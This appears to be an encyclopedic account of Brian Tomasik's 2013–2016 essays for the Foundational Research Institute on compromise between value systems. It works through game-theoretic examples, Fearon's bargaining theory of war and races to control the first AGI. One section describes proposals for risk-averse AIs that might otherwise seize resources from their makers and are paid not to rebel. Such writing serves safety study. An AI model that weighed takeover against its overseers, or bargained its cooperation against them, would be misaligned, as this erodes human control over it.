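# The Foundational Research Institute's writings on compromise between value systems, 2013 to 2016

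## The institute, its aims and the game theory it used

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small organisation that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Between 2013 and 2016 it published essays about conflict between value systems, meaning what different people or groups ultimately want for the world. Brian Tomasik, an American writer and former Microsoft engineer, wrote most of them. His central claim was that rivals who want different things will usually all do better, on average, by agreeing on a compromise than by fighting until one of them controls everything. He also advised people to help other people's value systems when doing so requires little sacrifice.

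The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates the founding of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) to July 2013. It lists no expenses for that year, because volunteers did the work, and 28,422 US dollars for 2014. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to find a name for the institute, and left Microsoft that October to do research. In his résumé, Tomasik calls himself a co-founder, without naming any others, and says he raised the whole 2015 budget and hired the first full-time employee. GBS Schweiz, one of two Swiss bodies that carried out FRI's activities in 2015, described him as the institute's director. Both bodies were predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time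 and money.

Other people also wrote for FRI, mostly later and on other subjects. Lukas Gloor wrote its mission page and, with David Althaus, a September 2016 paper on the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Kaj Sotala, who received an AI safety grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, also worked there. Caspar Oesterheld published his proposal for cooperation across the multiverse under FRI's name in August 2017. The case for compromise is largely Tomasik's, though he thanked Carl Shulman for many of the ideas in it.

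FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. Announcing the change, Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and noted that the United Kingdom, where the staff had just moved, restricts use of the word "institute". The staff deliberately left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. CLR moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. The old essays are now on CLR's website, some with CLR's name on the title page.

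### A minority view about the future

FRI's founders held a suffering-focused ethics, a term for moral views that give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Gloor wrote in *Our Mission* that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression. He counted the suffering of animals and of possible future artificial minds along with that of humans. Most people who hold such views also care about other things, and Gloor wrote that the institute valued happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals. The strictest of these views is negative utilitarianism, in which only reducing suffering matters.

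Such views lead to unpopular conclusions about the far future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a piece from 2011, two years before the institute was founded, which concludes that colonising space would probably increase total suffering. Many people regard settling the galaxy as the best thing humanity could do. The piece recommended working to make a spacefaring future less bad rather than trying to stop them, because so many people care about having one.

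Tomasik's essays usually put the whole "future light cone" at stake, meaning all the space that our descendants could ever affect. This region is limited because nothing travels faster than light. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013), the rivals race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least the general abilities of a human mind. The winner can take over the light cone and enforce its values there.

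A small group has poor prospects in a race like that, and an example with invented numbers shows why it might prefer to bargain. Suppose suffering reducers have a 2% chance of ending up in control, and everybody else, treated as one bloc, has a 98% chance. Each side scores 100 for complete victory and 0 for complete defeat. A side's expected value is the score for each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together, which is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2 for the suffering reducers and 98 for the majority. Now suppose that safeguards against the worst suffering would lower the majority's score from 100 to 99 and give the suffering reducers half of everything they want. If the two sides agree on the safeguards and call off the contest, the majority gets a certain 99 instead of an expected 98, and the minority gets a certain 50 instead of an expected 2.

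Economists call those improvements, 1 point for one side and 48 for the other, gains from trade. A change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. The parties have reached the Pareto frontier when one can gain only if another loses. The disagreement point is the pair (2, 98), which is what each side can expect without an agreement, and no sensible party accepts less than that for itself.

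This example depends on two conditions. The safeguards must require little sacrifice from the majority, a factual assumption that could turn out false. The minority must also have some chance of winning, because the majority grants the safeguards in exchange for the minority giving up that chance, so a group with no prospect of power has nothing to offer. Tomasik openly accepted the second condition, writing that compromise bargains are "necessarily weighted by power". This is awkward for a small movement, and it is one reason he looked for further grounds for cooperation that don't depend on each side's chance of winning a fight. He still ranked compromise among the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering, because he thought a future without it could be many times worse.

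### Risk aversion

In the example above, both sides gain because they care about different things. They can also gain when they want exactly the same thing, though not always. Suppose two rivals have equal chances of winning 100 units of some resource. If every unit is worth as much as the last, a guaranteed 50 units has the same expected value as a coin toss for all 100, so neither side has a reason to prefer a deal.

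Usually, however, the first units matter most. If the value of a holding is the square root of its size, winning all 100 units is worth √100 = 10, so the coin toss is worth 5 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth √50, or about 7.1. A party with such preferences is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers the certain share to a gamble with the same average. Tomasik compared the benefit to insurance. A householder is averse to the risk of a large loss and the insurance company, at that scale, is not, so both gain from the policy. One risk-averse side is therefore enough to make a deal attractive. His extreme case was an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself and has no use for the other galaxies. Her chance of winning the light cone is negligible, but a bargain could meet her wish with very few resources.

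### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

A deal can therefore exist that every party prefers to fighting. Whether the parties would stick to it is a separate problem, for which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's.

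| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Agreeing beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce the agreement.

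Game theorists normally recommend defection when the game is played only once. Some argue that players who reason alike should cooperate, an idea called superrationality that became important to FRI's researchers only in 2017. The essay *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, mentions this debate but doesn't pursue it, because it says most of life consists of repeated encounters.

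Repetition helps cooperation because players can respond to a defection in later rounds. A player using Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*. Steady cooperation against Tit for Tat then earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is at least ½. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns 5/(1 − *w*²), and cooperation does at least as well as this only when *w* is at least ⅔.

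The game also has to be open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another with the payoffs in the table. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist and mathematician Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and ran a second, larger tournament. Tit for Tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first. It also did well when Axelrod simulated a kind of evolution, in which programs with high scores became more common in the next generation.

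Tomasik took four lessons from this work, quoting them from Wikipedia's summary. They were to be nice, meaning never defect first; to be provocable, returning defection for defection and cooperation for cooperation; not to be envious of how well one's partner does; and not to be too clever. On envy, Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won on its total score across all its matches. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should offer cooperation first and help all value systems to some degree, in proportion to each system's power. If others do not reciprocate, suffering reducers should withdraw the help for a time.

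Tomasik was impressed that cooperation had emerged in Axelrod's tournaments with no institutions to enforce it, but the tournaments support his policy less than this suggests. Axelrod's programs saw every move correctly. Political movements often misread each other, and a single misread move can lock two Tit for Tat players into a long series of alternating retaliations. A more serious difficulty is that Tomasik himself described the race for the first AGI as a one-shot dilemma. He replied that the race has many intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or defect. This is true, but if everyone can see that the final step settles everything, they will expect defection there and have no reason to cooperate earlier. Repeated play therefore supports everyday cooperation among movements and governments better than it supports restraint when one of them could win the race outright.

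A version of one of Tomasik's essays, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, was posted on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter expected no cooperation over AI research because the situation looked like a prisoner's dilemma. The reply was that many real cases are repeated, for instance when a country moves ahead faster than it had agreed to, and that an international body could make side payments to discourage defection. Many private developers would be much harder to coordinate than two governments, which might at least be able to make treaties. Another participant objected that monitoring would have to catch a few programmers in a few rooms. The response was that this would indeed be much harder than verifying nuclear agreements.

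### The essays and their dates

These are the main essays on compromise and cooperation, each with the date when Tomasik first wrote it and the date of its last revision:

- *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*: 24 February 2013; 4 December 2017.
- *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*: 4 June 2013; 17 October 2013.
- *Gains from Trade through Compromise*: 26 July 2013; 18 February 2018.
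- *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*: autumn 2013; 5 February 2016.
- *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*: 23 October 2013; 21 December 2015.
- *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013): 5 December 2013; 29 February 2016.
- *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*: 3 January 2014; 7 June 2016.
- *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*: 16 January 2014; 17 October 2017.

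The first two essays are older than the institute itself.

Tomasik kept revising the texts, so the surviving versions differ from those of 2013. The first archived copy of FRI's website dates from 21 April 2014, according to Timelines, so web archives are of limited help with the earliest versions. FRI registered its web address on 30 August 2013, five weeks after Tomasik wrote *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. That essay probably appeared first on his personal site, since its PDF still links to a copy there.

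The PDF has CLR's name on its title page, but its wording seems older than that of the current web page. Most of the differences are trivial, but one affects the argument. In the PDF, compromise does not depend on your giving "some weight" to what others want. The web page has "some intrinsic moral weight", which makes it clearer that a purely strategic bargainer must still give others' wishes another kind of weight. In a note dated 20 July 2015 in the catastrophic-risks essay, Tomasik withdrew his support for reducing risks of human extinction from sources other than AGI.

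Other people's copies and catalogues can also mislead about when *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* was published. A mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum dates Tessa A's post of the essay 17 January 2014, but Tessa notes that it is a re-post for a later review of the decade's classic writing. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the essay as Tomasik (2015), with the date 29 August 2015. January 2014 is the better date for the original because it appears on the essay itself, and both CLR's own list and the references in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* give the year as 2014.

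Part of the essay is later than the original. The section on superrationality carries Oesterheld's name and cites his multiverse paper, which FRI first published on 10 August 2017, more than three and a half years after Tomasik wrote the original.

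## July 2013: why rivals with different values gain by compromising

The main example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* is a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to control the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The winner will decide the matter for the whole future. Tomasik gave each side a 50% chance of winning and scored victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each side.

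Tomasik then imagined an offer from the animal welfarists. They would eliminate 60% of the wild animals that suffer, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of each kind to preserve diversity, and add robot animals and computer simulations that don't suffer. He guessed that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. The welfarists would also get 60% of what they want, so each side would be guaranteed 60% instead of an expected 50%.

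The ecologists' score of 60 is doubtful because it depends on their caring mostly about diversity and large animals, and some of them don't. Tomasik himself quoted the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respect for nature includes respect for painful killings. He also mentioned in a footnote that the philosopher Daniel Dennett likes knowing there are real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with robots. An ecologist who values wildness for its own sake might score a managed reserve at 30, and would then rather fight. The example shows how compromise can produce a gain, but whether it would in a real dispute depends on what the people involved want.

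The example and its numbers also appear in an older-looking PDF of the essay, so they were probably not added in the last revision in 2018. But the PDF can't be the July 2013 text, because Tomasik cites a work by Steven Pinker dated 2014 in it.

### A curve that bulges

In an appendix, Tomasik described the best deals available to the two sides with the formula *D* = 100 − *A*²/100, where *A* is the animal welfarists' score and *D* is the deep ecologists'. He chose the formula only as an illustration, but it makes the argument easy to check.

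| Welfarists' score (*A*) | Ecologists' score (*D*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 61.8 | 61.8 | 123.6 |
| 70.7 | 50 | 120.7 |
| 90 | 19 | 109 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both sides get the same score when *D* equals *A*. Then *A*² + 100*A* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 61.8. The offer worth 60 to each side is therefore slightly worse than the best equal deal.

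Fighting can't match this, because the two sides' expected scores always add up to 100. If the welfarists win with probability *p*, they expect 100*p* and the ecologists expect 100(1 − *p*). On a graph, the possible pairs of scores form a straight line from one side's total victory to the other's. The curve of possible deals has the same endpoints but bulges outward between them, and the gain from compromise is the distance between the line and the curve.

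The curve bulges because each side can start with the concessions that matter least to it. The first 10 points for the welfarists take only 1 point from the ecologists, who give up insects they hardly care about. The last 10 points, from 90 to 100, take 19 from them, because by then the welfarists are removing the animals that the ecologists value most.

With even odds, every deal on the curve between (50, 75) and (70.7, 50) is, for both sides, at least as good as fighting. Compromise can also help when the odds are uneven. If the welfarists had only a 10% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 10 to them and 90 to the ecologists, and the deal at (10, 99) would give the ecologists 9 more points with no loss to the welfarists. More generally, Tomasik wrote in *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* that compromise can give each side more of what it wants than its fractional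 share of power. How the two sides would choose among the possible deals is a separate problem.

### Rivals who want different things

Tomasik expected a bulge whenever two value systems are not exact opposites. One reason is that rivals usually rank the same resources differently. He imagined a race between a faction that wants to fill space with simulations of flourishing minds and a faction that wants as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a pointless machine goal in writing about AI. The simulations need energy from stars, while the paperclips need iron and carbon from planets.

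Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The simulation faction values a star at 9 and a planet at 1, and the paperclip faction values a planet at 9 and a star at 1. Owning everything is worth 1,000 to either faction, so a fight with even odds has an expected value of 500 for each. Neither is risk-averse, so each values a 50% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed half, and can be treated as already owning 50 stars and 50 planets. If they trade so that the simulation faction has all the stars and the paperclip faction has all the planets, each has holdings it values at 900.

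The weaker side also gains when the odds are uneven. A simulation faction with a 20% chance in effect owns 20 stars and 20 planets, worth 200. If it trades its 20 planets for 20 more stars, it has 40 stars, worth 360. The trade also raises the value of the paperclip faction's holdings from 800 to 960. The swap would be pointless only if both factions valued stars and planets in the same ratio.

More familiar disputes can have the same structure. In another of Tomasik's scenarios, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it, and the campaigners prevent much of the suffering. Tomasik compared this to disputes over animal testing.

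### Rivals who want certainty

Risk aversion also makes the curve bulge, even when both sides want exactly the same thing, because each prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble. Tomasik credited Carl Shulman with pointing out how much risk aversion encourages cooperation.

Shulman had made the point about AI in 2011. In his abstract for a conference talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, he considered a machine that might be able to seize resources from its makers but isn't sure of success. He argued that machines with very different goals would nearly all be risk-averse about resources, and so would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless they were very confident of winning a conflict. Anna Salamon presented the work and described it as mostly Shulman's. In the transcript, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, she compared flipping a coin for the whole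 universe with splitting it 50/50 for certain, and called the advantage of splitting "gains from trade".

Her argument used an AI that wants copies of some genome, up to a maximum number. If the maximum is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach it, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If the maximum is about as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is vastly larger than that, its best hope is that unknown physics gives access to far more resources. It then mainly wants to run experiments, and owning twice as much of the universe doesn't double its chance of a discovery. Only the second case clearly favours fighting over compromise. This is a plausibility argument about imaginary goals, and it couldn't be tested because no such AIs existed.

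Tomasik applied the idea to people. He mentioned the egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and people who simply want humanity to survive, whose goal would use very little of the cosmos. Egoists could bargain as a group to avoid negotiating one by one, much as employees join a group insurance plan, and more powerful members could get better coverage.

He also counted negative utilitarians among the risk-averse, because they need only some computing power to study how to reduce suffering. This is less convincing, because they also care about what everybody else does with the remaining resources, and twice as many galaxies full of suffering are twice as bad for them. Without promises from others, a small research station would gain them very little. The gains for suffering reducers come mainly from safeguards that other people don't mind much. Tomasik described that bargain too, comparing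 computations that suffer to pollution. Negative utilitarians could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for other factions using painless algorithms that are slightly less efficient.

Certainty is valuable only if the other side will really deliver. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, quantifies this in a proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse and pay them not to rebel. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it. Suppose instead that the AI values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1, and sees a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment. It then prefers the payment once 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*w*)) is greater than 0.50, which takes about 394 dollars. If it saw only a 49% chance, no sum would be enough. Tomasik similarly observed that his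 egoist's expected value is roughly proportional to the probability that the compromise goes through.

### When a deal gains nothing

In a footnote, Tomasik conceded that some rivals gain nothing by compromising. Suppose one faction wants only paperclips and another only staples, neither is risk-averse, and the paperclip faction is twice as powerful. The paperclip faction values a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources as much as a two-thirds chance of getting everything, and the staple faction values a guaranteed third as much as a one-third chance of everything. The curve of possible deals is then the same straight line as the expected outcomes of fighting.

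Other agents would prefer to fight. Tomasik imagined someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter in the light cone, a 50% chance of winning it is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, whereas a guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4. He thought such agents were rare but worth being cautious about.

Agents who value resources by their square are less of an obstacle to compromise than this comparison suggests. Such an agent would accept a guaranteed share of about 71% in place of an even chance of winning everything, since 0.71² is about 0.5. Two of them can't both have that much, but a rival who values resources by their square root would settle for anything over 25%, because √0.25 = 0.5. These two demands add up to about 96%, so a deal is just possible. Even two agents who both insist on all or nothing could agree to toss a coin instead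 of fighting, if somebody could make the loser accept the result.

Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money, can also make compromise harder. Tomasik noted that offering people money to give up such a value seems to make them less willing to compromise, on modern issues such as Iran's nuclear programme as well as on abortion or holy places. People seem more willing to trade one sacred thing for another. A negotiator who reasoned only from the curve might therefore make things worse by offering a payment.

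### Fearon's theory of war

Tomasik's model leaves out the most familiar reason to avoid a fight, which is that fighting is destructive. That reason is central to a well-known article by the political scientist James Fearon, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states ever go to war if both sides could save lives and money by agreeing beforehand on the likely result.

He described war as a costly lottery. Two states are bargaining over 100 dollars. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole 100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each side, so both do better with any division from 31/69 to 69/31. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two states *c*A and *c*B, as fractions of what is at stake, any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p*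 + *c*B is better for both than war, and this range widens as war becomes more destructive.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, each state has some true probability of winning, even if the two states' estimates differ. Second, neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake. Fearon compared a leader who enjoys it to a compulsive gambler, and thought Hitler was a possible example. Third, the states can divide what they are fighting over.

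Fearon argues that states fight partly because they know things about themselves that their opponents don't, and have reasons to lie about them. If both sides in the example are sure of winning, each values war at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars can satisfy both. They can't resolve this just by talking, because every state wants to seem strong. Before the war of 1904, the Russians were almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not have explained its plans without making them less likely to work.

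*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), a survey that Tomasik also cited, gives a simple model of the problem. Country A is equally likely to be strong, with a three-quarters chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-quarter chance, and country B can't tell which. To be sure of peace, B must offer A as much as a strong country would accept, and a weak A will claim the same share. If each side loses 5% of the total by fighting, a strong A expects 70% from war, so B must offer 70% and keep 30%. B would win half the time on average, so it expects 45% from war and chooses to fight.

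Fearon's other main reason is that states often can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose two states, neither misinformed about anything, divide some land every year. Holding all of it for a year is worth 1, and each later year counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so holding it forever is worth 10. This year they are evenly matched, but from next year A would win a war 90% of the time. Each side loses 1 by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so A can take everything and B will not resist. The most A can give B this year is all the land for this year, worth 1, so B attacks. Both would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, but A has no way to guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger.

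A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the 100 dollars, attacking is worth 60 to either side, and no split of the 100 dollars gives both sides that much. Fearon doubted that this alone had caused wars, even in 1914, but thought it left fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

He was less convinced by the idea that some disputed things can't be divided. States can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Jackson and Morelli add two reasons for war. Leaders may gain from a conflict that harms their people, and when there are many parties, some group may always be able to block an agreement.

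Fearon's approach has become standard. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, write that their field once treated war as a way of winning something but now treats it as a failure of bargaining, and that widely used textbooks teach the newer view. They think the main challenge to it is doubt about whether leaders are rational. In a survey, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom stress the lack of enforcement. Without assurance of lasting peace, they argue, even a state that wants only security may attack because it fears that its opponent will strike first or is becoming too powerful.

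### Whether those reasons weaken Tomasik's case

Tomasik took from Fearon the result that two perfectly informed states should prefer negotiation to war, with a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning. He could also have applied Fearon's argument to the paperclip and staple factions, for whom his own model finds no gain from compromise. Both gain from a deal once the losses from fighting are included. If fighting wasted 5 points for each of them, they could expect about 62 and 28 from it, while a peaceful split would give them 67 and 33.

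Even with perfect information, states may fail to make the deal they prefer, as the example of the rising state shows. Tomasik knew that bargaining often fails, and asked why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. He tentatively suggested that estimating the odds may be harder than fighting, that each animal has reason to bluff, and that we may notice only the cases in which intimidation has failed. In a footnote he showed that evolution could in principle maintain a strategy of sharing with one's own kind and fighting outsiders. Animals that follow it get 1 from meeting each other, whereas an aggressive intruder gets −1 from meeting them and a timid one gets 0, so neither intruder can spread. This assumes that the animals can recognise their own kind, and a convincing impostor would ruin the arrangement.

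Tomasik cited Jackson and Morelli's five reasons for human wars but did not test his proposal against them. He hoped that very rational agents would come to agree about facts, possibly including who is likely to win, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. But in Fearon's account, states disagree because they hide information from each other, and being open-minded doesn't help much with an opponent who has reason to lie. Jackson and Morelli observe that such wars can end quickly, because fighting reveals who is stronger and the two sides can then make a deal. In a race that one side wins outright, the loser learns who is stronger too late to bargain.

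Indivisibility is a smaller problem, because even if only one group can control the first AGI, that group can use it to serve several value systems, much as a government can serve people who voted against it.

The inability to make binding promises is the most serious obstacle to compromise. Tomasik described one faction gaining control of everything its descendants could ever reach, and it is hard to think of a larger shift in power. The losers could not then punish a broken promise. Fearon illustrated the point with two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, because a dead man can't retaliate. This is a further problem for Tomasik's hope that the smaller steps in an AGI race would sustain cooperation.

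Tomasik's advice on timing could make matters worse. He thought the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering might grow a great deal, so he didn't want it to settle early for small concessions. He compared this to founders deciding whether to sell their company. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that. In Fearon's terms, though, a movement that expects to grow is a rising state, and its rivals have a reason to act against it while it is weak. This hardly matters until the movement comes close to real power, because before then it is too small to worry anybody.

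Despite these objections, rivals who could enforce a deal would still do better by making one. But the objections give reason to doubt that rivals will manage it, especially in the AGI race, where Tomasik thought the stakes were highest. He conceded much of this. He wrote that trade between value systems depends on clear and robust mechanisms for making and keeping agreements. Peaceful societies have these in their markets, contracts and courts, but he thought they would be much harder to create in the "wild west" of AI development. He called the search for them urgent.

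### Where the ideas came from

Tomasik drew most on Shulman's ideas. A discussion with Lucius Caviola had inspired him to write the essay, and he said the writings of Jonah Sinick and Paul Christiano had also influenced it. An email from Pablo Stafforini prompted the part about disagreements over facts. He also quoted Toby Ord's 2008 suggestion that charities on opposite sides of an issue cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they agree on.

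The economist Robin Hanson compared politics to a tug-of-war in which almost everybody pulls along the same contested line. Somebody who pulls the rope sideways, towards a change that few people oppose, meets much less resistance. Tomasik described two value systems that conflict on one question and agree on another. The side that cares more about the shared question can accept a loss on the contested one, and both sides still gain.

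Tomasik represented each value system as an arrow pointing towards what its holders want. Adrian Hutter suggested making the arrow's length represent the number of people who hold the view, and Tomasik proposed using their power instead. If the paperclip faction has twice the power of the staple faction, adding the arrows gives 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), or two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples. Tomasik pointed out that this sum misses opportunities for both factions to do better. For example, if somebody designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside it, the staple faction can offer to produce paperclips along with its staples in return for more than a third of the resources, and both factions gain. Adding arrows can't represent risk aversion either, so it leaves out much of the gain that Tomasik was trying to explain.

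Little of the underlying theory was new in 2013. Economists had long studied trade and insurance, Fearon had explained why a range of peaceful deals exists, and Shulman and Salamon had discussed splitting the universe with a rival machine. Tomasik applied the reasoning to people who disagree about ethics, and asked what a small group that cares mainly about suffering could gain by compromising.

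## How a bargain would be divided and kept, and what threats do to it

Many deals on the curve are better than fighting for both the ecologists and the welfarists, so they still have to choose one. Tomasik held that the choice must depend on power rather than fairness. He used "power" to mean a side's probability of winning if it kept fighting for everything, which he thought would be roughly proportional to its money, political support, cultural influence and technology, with some allowance for its potential to grow.

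Tomasik's reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. The deal that treats both sides equally gives each 61.8 points. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they expect 80 points from fighting, so they will reject the equal deal, however fair it is. He knew that this offends people's intuitions about democracy, but saw "no way around it".

Animals and minds that don't exist yet can't compete for control of the future, so a bargain weighted by power protects them only as far as people with power care about them. Power-weighting can also favour causes that most people now support. Tomasik imagined a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anybody to change his mind. A compromise between the farmer and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against slavery, because the opponents have nearly all the power. Two centuries ago, the same rule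 would have given slaveholders much of what they wanted.

### Dividing the gain

In an appendix that he may have revised as late as February 2018, Tomasik described several ways to choose a deal. All start from the disagreement point and give each faction at least what it expects from fighting, a requirement that game theorists call individual rationality.

The simplest case is transferable utility, where one side can give up a point and the other gains exactly one, roughly as with money. The Shapley value then gives a definite division. It credits each faction with what its arrival adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the factions could join the agreement. For example, the welfarists might expect 20 alone and the ecologists 80 alone, while together they can produce 120. The welfarists add 20 if they join first and 120 − 80 = 40 if they join second, so their Shapley value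 is the average, 30, and the ecologists get the remaining 90. With two factions, each gets its disagreement value plus half the surplus.

A deal among three factions can leave each better off than fighting would and still collapse. Suppose three equally strong factions can produce 120 points together, but any two can instead ally and take 100, leaving the third with nothing. The Shapley value gives each faction 40, but two that leave can get 50 each. No other division prevents this, because some pair will always have 80 or less between them and could get 100 by leaving.

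Tomasik noted that a stable agreement always exists in convex games, in which a faction adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. This example isn't convex, because the second member adds 100 and the third only 20, and Tomasik doubted that real situations are always convex. The lack of convexity is a particular problem for a small movement, because a dominant alliance may not need it as a member.

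Between the ecologists and the welfarists, utility isn't transferable, because the curve of possible deals bulges. For this case Tomasik used the solution of the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, some of the possible deals are:

| Welfarists (*A*) | Ecologists (*D*) | *A* − 20 | *D* − 80 | Product |
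|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 32 | 89.76 | 12 | 9.76 | 117.12 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 36 | 87.04 | 16 | 7.04 | 112.64 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |

Tomasik read off a solution of about (34, 88). The exact solution comes from substituting *D* = 100 − *A*²/100 and maximising (*A* − 20)(20 − *A*²/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3*A*² − 40*A* − 2,000 = 0, so *A* is about 33.3 and *D* about 88.9. The welfarists, with a fifth of the power, therefore get a third of what they want.

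Other solutions rest on different axioms but would hardly change the result here. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, or about (33.5, 88.8). Giving both sides equal gains would result in about (30.6, 90.6). There is less agreement when there are several factions and utility is non-transferable. Tomasik cited the game theorist Sergiu Hart's comparison of three proposals that can each give a different division, and hoped that one of them might come to seem the natural choice.

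The parties don't have to use any of these formulas. As Tomasik pointed out, every deal in the table is an equilibrium. If the ecologists insist on 84, the welfarists can do no better than accept 40, and if the ecologists insist on 91, no better than accept 30. But if the welfarists insist on 40 while the ecologists insist on 91, there is no deal and they fight.

### Waiting for more power

Tomasik expected concern for animals to increase dramatically in the coming decades, and remarked that moral beliefs, unlike the stock market, don't follow a random walk. This is why he compared settling early to selling a start-up too soon. The comparison is only partly right, because a start-up's price already reflects the growth that buyers expect. Power in Tomasik's sense is the probability of winning in the end, so it also reflects expected growth. Waiting therefore helps a movement mainly when its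 rivals underestimate it.

Suppose the welfarists' true chance of winning is 40%, but the ecologists think it is 20%. Nash's solution, calculated from the ecologists' estimate, gives the welfarists 33.3 points. They expect 40 points from fighting, so they should hold out.

Now suppose both sides agree that the movement has a 20% chance, because it is equally likely to fizzle out or to grow until it has a 40% chance. If they settle now, the welfarists score 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. If they wait, the welfarists end up with either nothing or 52.2, and the ecologists with either 100 or 72.7. The averages are 26.1 and 86.4, so both sides can expect to do worse by waiting.

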